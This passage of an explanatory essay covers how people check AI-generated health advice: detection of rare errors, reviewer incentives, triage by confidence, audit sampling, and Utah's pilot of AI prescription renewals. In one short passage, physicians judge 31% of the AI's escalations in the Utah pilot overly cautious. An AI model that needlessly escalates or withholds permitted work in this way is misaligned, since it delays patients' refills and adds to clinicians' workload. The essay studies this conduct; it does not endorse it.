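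Evans and colleagues admit that the two settings differed in more than how common the cancers were. They could not have added a large number of cancers to a real clinic's cases without everyone noticing. But the radiologists believed that the clinic cases were real patients, which, if anything, should have made them try harder there.

When targets are rare, people seem to stop looking sooner and to want more evidence before they call something a target. In the mammogram study, false alarms were also lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), although that difference could be chance. Some misses also seem to happen because a person who has pressed the "nothing here" button hundreds of times presses it again too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to wandering attention. Its participants were 60 members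 of the public who searched for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time.

The rarity of each particular target also matters. In a phone game that imitates airport screening, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. An AI that gets 2% of its health answers wrong makes many different kinds of error. A checker might see a garbled dose every week and a dangerous omission about kidney function twice a year. If checking AI answers is like the game, the checker could be much worse at catching the second kind than their overall detection rate suggests.

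As a service's AI improves, its experts may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors because errors have become rare. For example, suppose experts check 10,000 answers from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time and catch 90% of the errors. Suppose they then check 10,000 answers from a later version that is wrong 0.5% of the time and catch only 60% of the errors.

| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
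| Errors in 10,000 answers | 500 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| Errors found | 450 | 30 |
| Errors missed | 50 | 20 |
| Checks per error found | 22 | 333 |

Users are better off with the newer AI, since 20 errors get past the experts instead of 50. But if the experts still caught the same share of errors as before, only 5 would get past them.

The 90% and 60% figures are made up for the example. Nobody has run the mammogram experiment on AI answers, and reading a paragraph differs from scanning an image. A misleading paragraph may contain no spot that looks wrong, as in the case of the knee. The effect of rarity could be smaller in text, because a physician who follows the meaning is doing more than waiting for a target to appear, or larger, because fluent prose gives so few visible signs of error. The mind-wandering explanation should still apply to anyone who has read hundreds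 of acceptable answers in a row.

### Ways to keep a checker looking

The usual suggestions for reducing the low-prevalence effect have a poor record, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at yet, making them wait before answering, and splitting the image in half all failed to eliminate the effect. Filming people as they searched made them better overall but no better at finding rare targets in particular. Having a second person do the same search has had mixed results and doubles the cost.

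The effect vanished when people were asked to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was there. But this meant they picked something every time, and the effect came back when they then had to decide whether that item was a target. A physician told to find the weakest claim in every AI answer might well read more closely, but would still have to decide whether that claim was bad enough to change.

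Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. Their 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T. In some blocks the researchers added 50 trials, of which either half or all contained a T, and told the students after each added trial whether a T had been there. The students then found more of the real Ts. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were the same kind as the real one. The planted trials seem to work by making targets feel more common, since the feedback alone did not explain the gain.

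Airports already test screeners in a similar way. Software projects a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain. A service that checks AI answers could plant faulty ones in the queue, but the letter experiment suggests that these would need to resemble the errors the AI really makes. Planting wrong doses might do little to help a checker notice missing kidney warnings. A service that doesn't yet know what errors its AI makes can't plant the right ones. The extra trials in the letter task also increased the workload by a fifth. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than a second reader.

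### The price of vigilance

All of this assumes that checkers are trying. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have studied how to motivate them, and Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, describes the problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer usually can't see how carefully someone reads, only the results. As the AI gets closer to always being right, the results are more often good even when the checker doesn't read carefully, so the employer has to pay more to make careful reading worthwhile.

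A stripped-down version of the argument needs only one line of algebra. Let the employer pay a bonus b for each answer that turns out to be right. Reading an answer properly costs the checker k in time and effort. If the checker approves without reading, the answer is right with probability 1 − p, where p is the AI's error rate. If the checker reads it and catches a fraction d of errors, the probability is 1 − p(1 − d). Reading therefore improves the chance of a bonus by p × d, and it pays only if

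$$b \times p \times d \ge k$$

Suppose a check takes $4 of expert time and catches 60% of errors. If the expert earns a bonus whenever the final answer is right, the bonus must be at least $333 to make checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and $3,333 when it is wrong 0.2% of the time. Finding a single error costs the same amount in expert time, but the employer owes the bonus on almost every answer, because almost every answer is right even without a check.

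Under the formula, a small difference in skill can also decide whether a checker reads the answers or approves them unread. With a bonus of $350 and an error rate of 2%, a checker who catches 60% of errors gains $4.20 by reading each answer and will read all of them, while one who catches 55% gains $3.85 and will read none.

Other contracts are cheaper. An employer could pay only for errors found, which brings the expected cost back to $4 per check. But at an error rate of 0.2%, the checker would find only one error in 833 answers and would be tempted to report false ones. Fining checkers for missed errors would cost the employer little, but each fine would have to be $3,333, and the employer would first have to discover the misses. A doctor's legal liability works somewhat like such a fine. Planted errors help with both contracts because they raise the share of answers on which careful reading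 earns a payment or avoids a fine, and the employer knows which answers contain them.

The model assumes that physicians will skip any work that doesn't pay, which is unfair to most of them. Many would read carefully for a flat salary because a patient depends on the result. But we shouldn't rely too much on that, because money and conscience can make people try without making rare errors easier to notice. The radiologists in the mammogram study had every reason to think a woman's life depended on each image, and they still missed 30% of the cancers.

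### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

The evidence so far comes from patents, X-rays and letters on a screen. The closest test for AI-written medical advice is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Many health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now have an AI draft the reply for the doctor to check, edit and send.

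*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, a PcMED Project summary for clinicians, describes a study in which 20 primary care physicians from one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four drafts contained either a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each one. Only one physician fixed all four. If experts normally missed two thirds of errors, checking all million answers in the example at the start would still let through about 13,300 of the 20,000 errors.

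epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) dealt inadequately with the errors. Roughly three in ten physicians must therefore have edited a faulty draft and left the error in it. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these physicians as careful.

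Afterward, 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, although four of the 18 drafts were faulty.

The physicians' task may partly explain why they did so badly. They had a patient to reply to and a reply already written, so they could easily have asked themselves whether they would be comfortable sending it instead of whether it was true. The lay volunteers in CSIRO's experiment were asked directly whether each answer was right, and with the full article in front of them they caught about three quarters of the wrong answers, despite having no training. The comparison is loose, because the volunteers had to match an answer to a text, while the physicians had to notice what a reply had left out. Rarity was not the main reason the physicians missed errors, since 22% of the drafts were faulty, far more than the 1% in the mammogram study.

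### When the AI speaks first

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny *automation bias*. A physician who misses an error in a draft may be showing this bias, or may not have known enough to catch it. Comparing physicians' performance when the AI is wrong with their performance when it is right would help tell these apart.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult it. One group's AI gave error-free recommendations, while the other's gave some erroneous ones. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%, so training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to eliminate the difference.

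Good advice presumably helped the first group, so the 11.6-point gap overstates the harm from bad advice. If these physicians would have scored 80% without any AI, good advice added about 5 points and bad advice took away about 7. If they would have scored 73%, bad advice did no harm and the entire gap comes from the first group's gain. Separating the two effects would require a third group working without AI.

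The distinction matters less to a service that relies on experts to catch the AI's errors than it does to psychology. Such a service needs physicians who get the right answer when the AI gets it wrong. If they fail, the user receives the same bad advice whether the AI's answer misled them or they would have failed anyway. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the AI's answer misleads physicians, having them form an opinion before they see it might help, though this would take more time. If they wouldn't have known the answer themselves, the service needs different experts.

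### From the simulation to a Tuesday afternoon

There are reasons to think the true figure for physicians in daily practice is lower than numbers like "two thirds missed", and other reasons to think it is higher. Such numbers are easy to repeat, and people will be tempted to use them as the detection rate of physicians in general.

If real drafts are wrong 2% of the time rather than 22%, physicians should expect fewer errors and probably look less hard, which suggests they would catch a smaller share of them. It is also harder to concentrate in a busy clinic than in a study session, and people may take more care than usual when they know someone is watching.

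On the other hand, a physician in a study has nothing to lose by sending a bad reply to an invented patient. A physician in practice may have known the patient for years and remember the water pill without being told. The researchers also chose the errors, and with only four drafts, a different set might have been much easier or harder to catch. Even without these problems, the estimate would be uncertain because it comes from 20 physicians in one hospital system.

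Practice differs from the simulation in another way. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts, although changes to the prompts raised the figure from 12% to 20%. The system also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which added to the text professionals had to look at and gave them less reason to read the drafts.

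Professionals who reject four drafts in five may still not be checking the ones they send. They may skip drafts that are long or stiff, or that concern patients who need a phone call, and then send the rest without much thought. Usage logs record whether someone used a draft but not whether it was right, so a hospital also needs to know how many of the drafts its staff sent contained an error.

Simulations are better suited to comparisons. If physicians who see the patient's drug list alongside the drafts catch twice as many errors as those who don't, the difference is informative even if neither group's detection rate matches real life. Simulations can also refute strong claims. The finding that 19 out of 20 physicians let at least one faulty reply through is evidence against the claim that a physician's review makes AI advice safe.

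A health system could measure the detection rate itself by copying the mammogram study. It would plant a few faulty drafts among the real ones, spread out over months, and block any that a physician tried to send. This is harder with messages than with old X-rays, because each planted draft needs a believable patient, and the physician may know all of their real patients. Evans and colleagues described their version as challenging to run but suggested that a service could make it routine.

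## Which answers should be sent to an expert?

Experts who check a random 5% of the million answers in the running example spend 98% of their time on answers that are fine. They would do better to spend the same hours on answers that are more likely to be wrong, or that would do more harm if wrong. *Triage* means choosing which answers go to an expert and which go straight to the user.

### Harm avoided per minute

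For any one answer, let p be the chance that it contains an error, d the chance that an expert would catch the error, H the harm that catching it would avoid, and t the minutes the check takes. On average the check avoids p × d × H of harm, so its value per minute is

$$\frac{p \times d \times H}{t}$$

A service with a fixed amount of expert time ranks its answers by this score, and its experts check them from the highest score down until the time runs out.

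Suppose an answer about combining two drugs has a 3% chance of being wrong. An expert would catch the error 60% of the time in a five-minute check, and catching it would avoid a harm of 10,000 on some common scale, such as dollars. The expected harm avoided is 0.03 × 0.6 × 10,000 / 5, or 36 per minute of the expert's time. An answer about a rash has a 10% chance of being wrong, an expert would catch the error 80% of the time in two minutes, and the harm is 200, which works out to 8 per minute. The drug answer goes first, even though the rash answer is more likely to be wrong and takes less time to check. The harm figures are guesses, but the 10,000 would have to be more than 4.5 times too high to reverse the order.

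Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use nearly the same score, with the chance of repairing a wrong answer in place of d. They note that taking the highest score first only approximates the best selection when checks can't be split. For example, with five minutes left, an expert would do a two-minute check worth 80 (40 per minute) before a five-minute check worth 180 (36 per minute), leaving too little time for the second. This makes little difference over thousands of checks.

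The researchers tested the score on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by the full score or by risk of error alone. But the evidence supplied was enough to correct about 102 of the errors selected by the full score, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk alone. The study used fixed rules to decide which errors were correctable and involved no human reviewers.

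The full score favored wrong numbers, which are easy to replace, and selected none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. It left more serious error unreviewed than ranking by risk did, by the study's own severity weights. This is partly because the study gives no credit for withholding an answer that nobody can repair. For a lay user asking about drugs, getting no answer is usually safer than getting a wrong one, so d should include errors that an expert can recognize but not fix.

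H also depends on what the user will do next. Suppose missing a serious cause is five times as bad as a needless emergency room visit, so someone should go if the chance of a serious cause is above one in six. If the AI puts the chance at 60%, and an expert might move it to 30% or 90%, the advice is to go either way, so the check is worth nothing, however much the expert knows. If the AI puts the chance at 20%, and the expert is equally likely to move it to 5% or 35%, the advice changes half the time. At 5%, the expected harm of going is 0.95 of a needless visit, and the expected harm of staying home is 5 × 0.05, or 0.25. Staying home reduces the expected harm by 0.70, and the expert changes the advice half the time, so the check is worth 0.35 of a needless visit.

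Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call this quantity boundary regret. They estimated it for five radiologists and an AI classifier reading 500 chest X-rays. When they treated a false alarm as being as bad as a missed disease, a radiologist's opinion tended to add more value on the X-rays where it added more information. When they treated a false alarm as five times as bad, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value in about 97% of the cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, because it would not have changed the decision.

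### Half the errors in 5% of the answers

In the running example, suppose the 5% of answers that go to experts contain half of the errors. Experts then see 10,000 errors and catch 60% of them, so 14,000 reach users instead of 19,400. Experts spend 17 minutes per error caught instead of 2.8 hours. One in five of the answers they read is wrong, rather than one in fifty, which should also make errors harder to overlook.

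Only a good selector can get half the errors into such a small set of answers. The usual measure of a selector is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table assumes that the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC of the selector | Share of errors in the 5% sent to experts | Errors reaching users |
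|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 19,400 |
| 0.71 | 19% | 17,700 |
| 0.77 | 26% | 16,900 |
| 0.90 | 53% | 13,700 |
| 1 | 100% | 8,000 |

The selector in the bottom row achieves the same result as checking every answer, with a twentieth of the expert attention. No selector can do better unless the experts also catch more of the errors in the answers they check.

### Who or what does the choosing?

The simplest way to select answers is to let users press a button to ask for an expert. Users know their situation and the stakes, but they can't judge p. The woman with the sore knee would press the button only if something about the answer bothered her, and "yes, with food" probably wouldn't.

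Fixed rules by topic are almost as simple. A service could send every question about drug combinations, pregnancy or chest pain to an expert. Such rules mostly track H, so they work even when the AI is confident and wrong. Regulators can also read them. But common topics soon use up the expert hours. If a tenth of the million answers involve drugs, the rule would send 100,000 to experts, but 1,667 expert hours cover only 20,000 five-minute checks.

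Another option is to compare answers from several models, or several answers from one model, and send the question to an expert when they disagree. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, used disagreement between an AI and physicians to limit the work of their reviewers, who needed about 20 minutes per case. They studied 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic where the AI made recommendations to the treating physician. The reviewers judged all 199 visits where the physician's decisions differed from the AI's, but only a random sample of 85 of the 262 where they matched.

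Disagreement can't reveal an error that every source shares. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), two small language models answered each question 20 times. On math problems, answers that came up more often were more likely to be right. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, agreement was almost no guide to correctness unless all 20 answers matched, and even then the better model was right only 79% of the time. Larger models may do better.

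A service can also train a model to choose which cases go to an expert, an approach called *learning to defer*. It grew out of rejection learning, which dates back to 1970 and hands over any case where the machine's confidence is too low. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, report that later researchers objected that this ignores how good the human is. Learning to defer also estimates the expert's chance of being right and gives the case to whoever is more likely to be right. If the AI is 70% likely to be right about a rash and the doctor on duty 60%, the AI keeps the case.

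Taken literally, that rule sends every case to the best expert on the team. Alves and colleagues instead predict each expert's errors, then assign cases to minimize the total cost of errors within each expert's workload limit. In simulated fraud reviews with nine artificial analysts, this lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Most such systems learn from a fixed set of past cases, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). For a new service for lay users, experts would have to spend hours building that set before the system saved them any time.

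Saketos and colleagues also take account of the line in front of the expert. Their system escalates an answer when

$$c\,(1-h) > M(b)$$

where c is the cost of a wrong answer, h is the chance that the AI is right, and M(b) is the cost of adding one more case to a line of b, including the extra delay. The same answer might therefore go to an expert on a quiet night and straight to the user on a busy Monday. This makes sense for the service as a whole, though the Monday user might not agree. The model also assumes that experts are always right.

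### How well does confidence predict errors?

The easiest way to estimate p is to ask the AI itself, since most models will attach a percentage to an answer when asked. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models", which choose among given options and return a probability for each. On 1,273 medical exam questions, their AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. One of them, JEV, gave 877 of its answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 15 of those were wrong. Experts who checked its other 396 answers would have seen 90% of its 149 errors.

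That is a strong result for triage, but error rates at the same 0.90 cutoff ranged from 1.7% for JEV to 12.8% for another model. A service that switches models therefore needs to find a new cutoff.

A model can be badly overconfident and still be useful for triage. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave a model 87 open mathematics problems. Its stated chance of solving them averaged 62%, but it solved 10%. Yet it tended to give higher chances to the problems it solved, with an AUROC of 0.71. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that when the number of reviews is fixed, only the order of the scores matters.

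This holds if the service ranks by confidence alone, but the triage score multiplies p by the harm, so the size of p matters too. Suppose the AI puts the chance of error at 0.3% for the drug answer and 5% for the rash answer, when the true figures are 3% and 10%. The AI ranks the two chances of error correctly, but the scores become 3.6 and 4, so the rash answer wrongly goes first.

So a service that covers many topics needs *calibrated* confidence, meaning that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 questions in each of 20 medical specialties. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 percentage points for skin questions and 14 for social and preventive medicine. Using a more accurate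 model doesn't reliably fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Five scored worse than they would have by guessing at random on four-option questions and stating 25% confidence each time.

All the medical results so far come from questions with answer options, which real users don't supply. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of its 12 models were almost perfectly calibrated on a multiple-choice medical exam. On short factual questions without options, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 49 to 84 points. Those questions weren't medical, so both the subject and the format differed. But models also get fewer medical questions right without options. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports average accuracy of 57.0% for open-ended diagnoses and 76.9% for multiple choice.

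The test closest to lay use is *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, in which somewhat older models explained radiology reports to patients. The models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.12 at best). One model, Grok, gave 69% of its answers the maximum confidence score, so a service can't use confidence to rank those answers.

An AI's confidence can also mislead when information is missing. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, removed the correct option from 500 medical questions and offered "insufficient information" instead. Some of the five models kept choosing a wrong option with high confidence. An AI that hasn't been told how well a user's kidneys work may be just as confident in its advice about ibuprofen.

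### One radiologist or two

The strongest test of triage comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

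Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with the same rate of false alarms. Slightly fewer cancers were found between screenings in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could be chance, but the trial met its preset standard of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. Earlier results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. That is most of the reduction triage could achieve here, since dropping the second reader for everyone would have cut the work by about half.

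The trial can't show how much triage contributed to the extra detections, because the software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, as ecancer reports. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. If a company sends 5% of its answers to experts, no expert reads the other 95%, which is a much bigger step than going from two radiologists to one.

Mammograms are also unusually well suited to triage. The software looks for one disease in one kind of image, and its score estimates the patient's risk of cancer, which is easier to define than the chance that a paragraph of advice is wrong. Screening programs learn within about two years which cancers they missed, so they can test whether low scores mean low risk. An open-ended health answer can contain a wrong dose, leave out a warning or rest on a misreading of the question, and nobody keeps a register of chatbot users who were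 later harmed.

### Confident errors

If an AI is confident but wrong, triage by confidence sends the answer straight to the user, and the service never discovers the error. Risk scores for mammograms can fail in the same way. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 1,254 breast cancers and found that 80% had the highest risk score, 10, but 26 (2.1%) had the lowest, 1. Radiologists had also missed 23 of those 26, and some may not have been visible yet. If nobody had read the mammograms with a score of 1, the program would have missed only 3 of the 949 cancers it found at screening.

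Few people would object to those odds, but they look worse for exam answers. About 10% of JEV's errors came with a probability of at least 0.90, although that group of answers was much larger. For open-ended advice, the share is unknown and could be higher.

Experts' corrections won't necessarily fix the problem, because they cover only the answers that reach experts. Saketos and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. If the first few answers that experts check at some confidence level happen to be right, the service starts releasing every answer at that level. It then gets no more corrections there, so its estimate of accuracy stays too high. They propose a pessimistic estimate that starts at zero and rises only as experts complete more checks, so the service sends more answers to experts while it has little evidence. On the medical questions, a version that treated agreement between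 answers as a reliable measure of accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best pessimistic version. However, the method assumes that the AI's accuracy at each confidence level never changes, and a model update could change it suddenly.

A simpler remedy is to keep sending some low-risk answers to experts at random. Suppose the service in the running example moves 5,000 of its 50,000 checks from the lowest-ranked answers selected by triage to randomly chosen low-risk answers. The checks it gives up would have caught at most 600 errors. The randomly chosen answers contain about 53 errors, of which experts catch 32, so up to 570 more errors reach users.

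In return, the service finds mistakes that its selector missed. If several of the 32 are missing kidney warnings, it can add a rule that sends every question about painkillers and blood pressure drugs to a pharmacist, no matter how confident the AI is.

The random answers should go into the main queue without a label. Only about 1% of them would be wrong, and experts would be more likely to miss such rare errors if they checked these answers separately than if they checked them in the main queue, where nearly one answer in five is wrong.

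## Can checking a sample replace checking each answer?

The 5,000 random checks in the last example catch only 32 errors, but they also give a rough estimate of how often the AI is wrong in the answers that no expert reads. A set of answers that experts check to make this estimate is called an *audit sample*. The experts are testing the system, much as a factory tests a few parts from each batch, and if the system does well enough, the remaining answers go to users unchecked.

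### How many clean checks are enough?

Suppose experts check n randomly chosen answers and find nothing wrong. The AI may still make errors that the sample happened to miss. If its true error rate is p, each check comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and all n do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution to

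$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of n answers contains no errors, the overall error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the *rule of three*. After 250 clean checks, the error rate is therefore below about 1.2%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean checks.

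| Clean checks | Hours at two minutes each | Error rate is below | Same, if experts catch only 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |

The last column accounts for errors the checker misses, which make a clean verdict weaker evidence. If the checker catches a fraction d of errors, the limit becomes 3/(n × d).

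Sampling is attractive because the number of checks the rule requires doesn't depend on the total number of answers. Thirty thousand checks take 1,000 hours whether the AI gives a million answers or a billion. Checking all billion would take about 33 million hours. A small sample also leaves time for better checks. The 1,667 hours in the running example allow two minutes for each of 50,000 answers, or 100 minutes for each of 1,000.

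But checking a small sample reveals little about rare errors. If an AI is wrong once in 200 answers, 250 checks of its answers will find no errors 29% of the time. If 40 million people each ask one health question a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 still means 4,000 wrong answers a day.

### An AI judge that experts correct

A company can also have a second AI read every answer and flag the bad ones. This takes no expert time, but the judge makes mistakes too. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses expert verdicts on a small random sample to correct the judge's verdicts on everything:

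$$\text{estimated bad share} = J_{\text{all}} + (E_{\text{sample}} - J_{\text{sample}})$$

J is the share of answers that the judge flags, and E is the share that experts find bad.

Suppose the judge flags 4% of 100,000 answers as bad. Experts check a random 500 and find 6% bad, while the judge flagged about 3.5% of the same 500. The judge therefore undercounts by about 2.5 percentage points, and adding that to its 4% gives an estimate of about 6.5% for all the answers. This is higher than the experts' 6% because the judge flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average.

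If the sample is random, even a badly biased judge doesn't bias the estimate. The judge's accuracy affects only the margin of error. Suppose it misses half of the bad answers (3% of all answers) and wrongly flags another 0.5%. The margin is then about plus or minus 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for the experts' 500 checks alone. Without the judge, the experts would need about 800 checks to match that, so it saves them ten hours. A judge that flagged answers at random would widen the margin to 2.6 points, although a refined version of the method gives a poor judge less weight.

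That saving is useful but modest. The estimate is also only as accurate as the experts' verdicts. If they miss 40% of the bad answers and never object to a good one, the true share of bad answers is about 11%, not 6.5%. Even an accurate estimate doesn't identify which answers are bad. In this example, about 3,000 bad answers that the judge never flagged would remain among the 100,000.

### Two hundred and fifty patients in Utah

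Utah is testing whether an AI can perform well enough for reviewers to check only a sample of its answers instead of all of them. In January 2026, Doctronic, a New York health technology company, began using an AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

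The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the contract that the state and the company signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. The AI then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It can't start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, and it may renew only about 190 listed drugs.

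| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Error rate if every check is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy gets it | Below 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward | Below 0.3% |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on volume |

The last column applies the rule of three, counting one decision per patient. The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

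The first threshold is 250 patients in total. The signed agreement twice gives the figure as the first 250 patients and never mentions drug classes, and a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), describes it the same way. Medical Economics (2026) instead reported that physicians would review 250 decisions in each class of drug. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that would have meant at least 2,250 reviews before any renewal went out without a physician's approval.

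The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It objected on medical grounds that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment of the dose, side effects and new interactions, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that the pilot was already operating at the standard of care because every renewal still needed a physician's approval. They added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it failed to meet safety benchmarks. This is a good answer about the patients of April 2026, but a poor one about the phases that made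 the pilot controversial, Phases Two and Three, when no physician will approve a renewal in advance.

In a policy memo two weeks later, the state made the better argument that ordinary renewals also often get little scrutiny (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). A covering clinician may approve a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent lab results, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Some patients would otherwise run out of medicine, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The AI should therefore be compared with an ordinary refill queue, not an ideal physician. But the office concedes that national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited, so nobody knows what error rate the AI has to beat.

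In May the state published results from the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both describe. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician then looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians thought 31% of those escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

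| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most when its AI and its physicians disagreed.

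Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One about seven months after launch, and there is no public sign that it had moved on by early December 2026. The contract's original twelve months would have ended in October, though it allows one extension of up to a year. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision in Phase Two, although Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a review of 10% of cases.

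Other companies are following. Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, plans to start using AI to renew prescriptions for common antidepressants and similar drugs in Utah by the end of 2026. A clinician will check each of the first 250 requests before the renewal goes through (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides that State of Utah officials prepared for the medical board, mentions about 40 new pilot proposals.

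### What does 91% agreement mean?

It is tempting to read the Utah results as an error rate of 9%, or of 3% after the second opinion. Neither reading is safe, because physicians also disagree with one another. Let e be the share of the AI's recommendations that are really wrong, d the share of those that a reviewer questions, and f the share of *correct* recommendations that the reviewer questions anyway. Then

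$$\text{share questioned} = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

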